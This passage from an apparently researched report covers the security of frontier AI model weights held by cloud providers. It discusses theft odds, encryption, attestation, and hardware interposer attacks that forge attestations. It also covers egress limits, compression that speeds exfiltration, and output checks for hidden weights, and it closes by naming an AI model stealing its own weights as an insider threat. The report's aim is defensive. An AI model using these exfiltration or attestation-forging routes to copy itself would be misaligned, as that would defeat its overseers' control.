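The chance that at least one of the four copies is stolen rises to about 33% over five years. A single theft gives the thief the whole model, even if the other three copies stay safe.

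The risks aren't independent. All four providers may use the same Nvidia software, so one flaw could expose them all. The developer's own system for sending out new versions of the model can probably write to all four, and a thief who took it over could get the weights without attacking any provider. When risks overlap like this, thefts tend to happen together, so the chance of at least one is lower than 7.8%. With a 2% risk at each provider, that chance must be between 2%, if one event exposes all four copies or none, and 8%, if a theft from one provider rules out a theft from the others.

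Attackers can also change the risk at each provider, because a patient thief who fails at one will try the next, and will probably start with the weakest. Suppose three providers each have a 1% risk of theft and a fourth has a 10% risk. The chance of at least one theft is about 12.7%, and most of it comes from the fourth provider. A developer that already uses three careful providers should worry more about the security of the fourth than about the number of copies.

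The 2% is only an illustration. Nobody can calculate a real rate, because there are no confirmed thefts of this kind and no reliable way to know how many have gone unnoticed. The rate would also depend on the attacker, since a provider might be very safe against criminals and much less safe against a state. Habryka's 6% can't be used instead, because it is one person's estimate of the chance that any of three companies would attempt a theft, and it doesn't cover outsiders who break in.

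### Whether it has happened

None of the break-ins described in earlier sections is publicly known to have led to the theft of weights from a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models of its time. The break-in at Fireworks AI came closest, and it involved customers' incomplete models. OpenAI's list of what its agents took from Hugging Face includes no weights. When Amodei announced the delay to Anthropic's next model, he said that no security incident had prompted it and that the company had no credible concern that one had occurred.

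Outsiders have gained access to Anthropic's models without taking the weights. In April 2026 the company learned that a few contractors at firms that label its data had exploited a flaw to get an access key and used it to run models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that this access was open for several weeks and that Anthropic closed it the same day it learned of it from an outside tip. The contractors could query the model but couldn't copy it.

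Weights have also leaked through trusted partners that weren't cloud providers. In January 2024, a model made by the French company Mistral appeared online, and Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said an employee of an early customer had leaked it. The model was old, and Mistral had distributed it fairly openly. But the leaker was someone at another company who had permission to use the weights, the kind of person Habryka and Karnofsky would later argue about.

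The lack of known thefts is better evidence against theft by criminals than against theft by states or rival companies. Criminals would probably try to sell a stolen frontier model or demand a ransom for it, and either would attract attention. A state or a rival company would want to study the weights quietly. Copying weights doesn't remove the original or interrupt the service, and thieves on the provider's own staff might also control the logs. Microsoft learned that its signing key had been stolen only because the thieves used it against a customer who was monitoring for intrusions. A rival that ran stolen weights on its own machines would give the owner no such warning.

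## Measures that reduce reliance on the provider

A developer may never learn that someone has copied its weights, so it needs measures that make copying hard. Some cost almost nothing, while others require a purpose-built data centre. They also protect against different attackers, and a measure that stops a criminal with a stolen password may not stop a technician who can open the server.

### Encryption and who holds the key

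Most providers encrypt customers' files automatically. This protects the files from someone who steals a disk, but not from an intruder with an authorised account, because the provider's storage system holds the key. According to Fireworks AI's *Data security*, the platform encrypts stored models, datasets and adapters, but it doesn't accept customers' own keys or offer encryption on the customer's side before upload. This encryption does little against an intruder who uses the platform's own credentials, as one did in October 2026.

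A developer can instead control the key, usually by putting it in a key management service, a program that decrypts data on request without revealing the key. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a paper by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs, compares three places to run this service.

The easiest place to keep the key that decrypts the model weights is the provider's own key service, but the provider controls the machines behind it and could bypass its rules. An outsider who took over the developer's administrator account could also edit the rules to let themselves decrypt the weights. If the developer runs the service on its own hardware, the provider can't change the rules, but a secure key server is difficult to build. The developer can also keep the key inside a protected part of the machine that runs the model. RAND's two highest security levels require this, but it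 is the hardest option to build, partly because some of these protected environments have no permanent storage.

Holding its own encryption key helps a developer most with backups, because an ordinary machine has to decrypt the weights to run the model. The developer can leave an encrypted copy with a second company that can't read it, and would then still have the weights after an attack like the one on CloudNordic. The copy is useless if the developer loses the key, and a thief who copies the encrypted file can keep it for years in case the key leaks.

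### Short-lived credentials

Short-lived credentials remove the need to store a permanent key in an environment variable. When a program needs a file, it requests access from an identity service. The service verifies the machine and program, then issues a token that works for one purpose and expires, perhaps after an hour. A thief who later copies the platform's database finds only expired tokens.

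Short-lived credentials do much less against an intruder who is still on the machine, because the intruder can keep requesting new tokens. Paige Thompson used temporary credentials in her attack on Capital One, and the person who attacked Qubole got new ones through roles that customers had forgotten.

Even a token that expires after an hour can give a thief enough time to copy a model's weights. A connection of 10 gigabits a second can carry 4.5 terabytes in an hour, more than enough for most models. The developer therefore has to limit what each token can read as well as how long it lasts. The main drawbacks of short-lived tokens are that older software has to be rewritten and that programs can't get new tokens when the identity service fails. Some outside services also accept only permanent keys.

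### Dedicated machines and audit rights

Renting whole servers keeps other customers off them, at little extra cost to a developer that would fill them anyway. It does not restrict the provider, or an intruder who has the provider's credentials, as the one at Zeabur did.

Audit rights are contract terms that let a customer, or an inspector it chooses, examine the provider's logs, buildings and staff procedures. They can uncover negligence, such as an unused administrator account, and give the provider a reason to keep better records. However, an insider who can alter the logs may still escape notice, and small customers have little power to demand such terms.

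Customers without audit rights can look for published checks of a provider's security claims. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that AWS's service terms include its claim that staff can't access Nitro machines, and that the security firm NCC Group checked the claim in 2023. But they warn that keeping staff from logging in typically still leaves the control plane as a risk.

### How confidential computing protects a running model

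Confidential computing is the only one of these measures that tries to protect weights from the owner of the machine while the model runs. The processor sets aside a protected environment, often called an enclave, and blocks all other software from reading its memory, including the hypervisor. It also disables the debugging tools that could reveal what a program is doing. In the design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the weights reach the enclave in five steps:

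1. The developer encrypts the weights, uploads them to ordinary cloud storage and keeps the key on a key server.
2. The provider starts an enclave with a small loading program that contains no secrets. The hardware calculates a fingerprint of this software, which would change if anyone altered the program.
3. The enclave creates a temporary pair of keys, one public and one private. The hardware signs a document containing the fingerprint and the public key. This signed document is the attestation.
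4. The key server checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the approved program. If they match, it encrypts the weights' key with the temporary public key and sends it to the enclave.
5. The enclave recovers the weights' key with its private key, decrypts the weights and runs the model.

If a dishonest provider started a different program to copy the weights out, the program's fingerprint wouldn't match and the key server wouldn't send the key. The protection therefore depends on the approved program being harmless. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend that the developer and the provider both read its source code, build it separately and check that the builds match. The developer must also remove old versions from the approved list, or an attacker could start one with a known flaw and use that flaw to get the weights.

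The GPU needs protection too, since it does most of the calculation. *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, from Nvidia, describes how the company's Blackwell chips provide this protection. Nvidia builds a private signing key into each GPU at the factory. An Nvidia service checks the GPU's signed report together with the CPU's. The developer can then release the key that decrypts the model weights. The system covers up to eight GPUs and encrypts the data that passes between them.

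Sources differ on whether model weights are encrypted in GPU memory. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, say they are. *CloakLM* (2026) says they are stored unencrypted behind access controls, because decrypting them at every use would be far too slow. *CloakLM*'s account is more specific and gives a convincing reason. If it is right, software outside the enclave can't read the weights, but someone who could read the memory chips directly might be able to.

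Speed is no longer a strong reason to avoid confidential computing. NVIDIA measured a slowdown of 1.0% to 7.5% when running a large public model. Asad and Grunseid, who work at the vendor Confidential.ai, measured about 1% to 3% with good settings and 30% to 40% with bad ones. Training slowed by 10% to 13%, because the GPUs exchange far more data. Both companies benefit from low figures, though Asad and Grunseid ran each test on the same machine with the protection on and off. They did not test whether the protection works.

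AWS, Google and Microsoft all offer some form of confidential computing. Google Cloud also provides software that encrypts a user's prompt so that only a server with a valid attestation can read it. However, *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* (elsiejang1) reported that Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, did not support confidential computing as of October 2025. A developer that uses several kinds of chip may be able to protect only some copies of its model this way.

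Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) describes a way to work around this problem. A small loading program in a separate virtual machine would decrypt the weights and pass them to the AI chip, and it would accept only code that several engineers had reviewed. Anthropic said it would still rely on its providers to secure the hypervisor and the building until chips had better support. It called the work early and did not promise to deploy it. The design would address only part of Oliver Habryka's worry about theft by a provider, because the provider would still control the hypervisor and the hardware.

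With the full version, an intruder who copied a server's disk through the control plane would get only encrypted weights, and one who took over the hypervisor couldn't read the enclave's memory. Either intruder could still delete everything. An attacker could instead target the developer, by changing the key server's rules or hiding malicious code in the loading program before anyone approved it.

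### Attacks by people who can touch the server

Confidential computing has flaws that an attacker can exploit through software alone. In April 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, an attack on AMD's version. A malicious provider could use it to read and change a customer's protected memory and to forge attestations, with a 100% success rate, according to Tom's Hardware (*Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*). AMD issued updates. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes another software attack, which extracts a secret that attestation depends on from an older generation of AMD server chips.

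Vulnerabilities to physical attacks are harder to fix. Since September 2025, researchers have published four attacks that use an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot. The table gives equipment costs, excluding the researchers' time. DDR5 is the newer of the two memory types.

| Attack | Memory | Equipment | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | DDR4 | About $50 | Access to the server to fit the interposer |
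| WireTap (2025) | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Access to the server; about 45 minutes to extract a key |
| TEE.fail (2025) | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Access to the server and control of its operating system |
| DDRop (2026) | DDR5 | $159 | One brief visit, then control of the server's software |

WireTap and TEE.fail only observe the encrypted data that the processor sends to memory. The same data at the same memory location always produces the same encrypted value, so an attacker can use repeated values to build a dictionary that links encrypted values to real ones, and eventually work out a secret key. The WireTap figures come from Particle.news' *WireTap Attack Steals Intel SGX Attestation Keys via DDR4 Interposer*. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) gives the time for TEE.fail as three minutes.

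Battering RAM and DDRop interfere with the memory. Battering RAM redirects the processor's memory requests, which lets the attacker read and write protected data. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) made a memory module ignore chosen writes without alerting the processor. The processor can check that data decrypts properly but not that it is the latest version, so it keeps using old contents that the attacker prepared. On Intel's system, the researchers used this to make a rogue virtual machine pass attestation as a trusted one. The effect on AMD's system was more limited, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

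For an AI developer, the forged attestation is the most serious result. A thief who can forge one doesn't have to extract the weights from memory, because the key server will send the key that decrypts them to the thief's own program. SecurityWeek reports that keys stolen with TEE.fail also undermine Nvidia's system by letting an attacker run AI workloads without any protection.

An attacker could steal an attestation key by tampering with a server that the developer doesn't use. The test equipment maker Keysight (2025) explains that a remote customer can't tell whether a stolen key signed an attestation, so one physical attack can undermine trust in many machines. A developer could reduce this risk by having its key server accept only machines on a list it has checked, so that the attacker would have to tamper with one of those machines.

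Intel and AMD replied that they had never promised protection against physical attacks. Intel (2025) said TEE.fail did not change its position, and AMD announced in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no fix. Both companies gave the same answer to DDRop, which a simple software update can't prevent.

The reply is accurate, since both companies had already published these limits. But many customers buy confidential computing to protect themselves from the provider, which owns the building. According to SecurityWeek, the Battering RAM researchers think that cloud employees, data centre technicians, police or someone in the supply chain could carry out such an attack. A foreign criminal would find it far harder to get into the building than to raise the $159. A provider's staff might need only a few minutes alone with the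 server and the help of a colleague who controls its software.

Confidential computing protects much better against remote intruders, including those who have taken over a provider's systems, than against the provider itself. It still makes theft by an insider harder, because a technician has to alter hardware, and cameras or inspections might reveal the tampering. A developer that wants protection from its provider must also control who can enter the room where the servers are kept.

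### Limits on outgoing data

A slow connection can make stealing a large model take months. Copying a model of *S* bits over a connection that carries *r* bits a second takes *S*/*r* seconds. A one-terabyte model is 8 × 10¹² bits, so copying it at 10 gigabits a second takes 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes. At 1 megabit a second, it takes 8 million seconds, or about 93 days, which gives the developer time to notice.

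The limit works however the intruder got in. As *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out, if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes that way. But the limit has to apply to the data centre's total outgoing traffic. If 10,000 servers could each send 1 megabit a second, an intruder who controlled them all could send a different piece of the model from each, and would again need only 13 minutes to steal the whole model.

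A thief can also steal weights faster by compressing them first. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, shrank a small model to a sixteenth of its size with little loss of quality. The same compression would cut 93 days to about six. A developer should therefore set its limit well below what the model's full size suggests.

A strict limit on outgoing data suits a model that only a few researchers use. It is harder to apply to a public service, because answers to users leave through the same connection. If each user receives ten pages of text a day, or roughly 30 kilobytes, a connection of 1 megabit a second can serve about 360,000 users. It carries 10.8 gigabytes a day, assuming requests are spread evenly. At the same usage per person, a service with 100 million users would send out 3 terabytes a day, three times the size of the model, even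 without images or audio.

An intruder who controls the server could hide pieces of the model's weights in normal-looking answers to their own accounts. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes checking the answers. A model chooses each word partly at random, but using the same random numbers reproduces the choice. A separate, isolated server uses those numbers to run the model again on the same prompt and looks for words the model would have been very unlikely to choose.

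In tests on a public model with 30 billion weights, checking the output left room to hide stolen data in less than 0.5% of it. For a one-terabyte model and about a terabyte of traffic a day, the researchers estimate that theft would take more than 200 days instead of one. The method requires extra computing and fails if the intruder also controls the checking server.

*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests having the most capable model send very short answers to a weaker model, which writes the full text for the user. The strong model could then operate under a much tighter output limit. Users might get worse answers, though, because the weaker model would do most of the writing.

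A limit on outbound network traffic doesn't stop a technician from carrying out a disk, so the developer still has to encrypt the stored model weights. If the provider's staff manage the network equipment, an insider or an intruder with a staff account can raise the limit. A limit built into hardware that the developer controls is safer, but a provider may not allow customers to install their own equipment.

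### Data centres of their own

A developer with its own data centre no longer has to trust a provider's staff or control plane, but it does have to trust its own staff and the companies that supply its chips, memory and building. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) warns that data centres for training advanced models hold so much value in one place that they attract capable states and sophisticated insiders. Official guidance for such sites is still at an early stage. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, is a first draft with basic recommendations.

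The most detailed public plan is for SL5, the highest of RAND's security levels. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes a network with no connection to the outside world. The weights stay in still more isolated areas within it, each in a single building. Only reviewed and signed code runs there, and hardware limits how fast data can leave. Larger transfers must go on encrypted disks. Shielding keeps radio signals from leaking from the equipment, and nobody works alone in the most sensitive rooms.

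The draft comes from a non-profit task force that wants AI companies to be able to reach this level by 2028 or 2029. The task force thanks security chiefs from Anthropic and OpenAI, among others, for their contributions, though that doesn't mean their companies will adopt the draft. The draft concentrates on work that takes years, such as constructing buildings and persuading chip makers to add features. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, still rely on the main processor to keep their memory isolated, and Nvidia doesn't promise protection against physical attacks.

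RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes a narrower design that developers could build now. It is for running finished models and uses one-way links that physically prevent data from flowing back. It also has limited connections, fixed software and few people with access. These restrictions remove much of what makes a cloud useful, but they are meant to bring the design to level 5, which RAND thought out of reach in 2024. RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and trial projects, so it would not replace the data centres that serve a public chatbot.

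Isolation also creates problems. Updating software rarely reduces the chance of picking up malicious code, as the European Commission did through a routine update, but it also leaves known flaws open longer. If the weights can't leave one building quickly, a fire or sabotage there could stop all work on the model. Companies that train one model across several sites might have to stop, because the sites exchange too much data to send on disks. Thiergart and colleagues list this as an unsolved question.

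The draft also leaves open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help. A company can check references and interview acquaintances, but it can't draw on everything an intelligence agency knows about a foreign spy. People inside such a building would have better access to the weights than almost any cloud technician has today. The draft also counts an AI model that tries to steal its own weights as an insider, but it doesn't yet include measures designed specifically for that threat.
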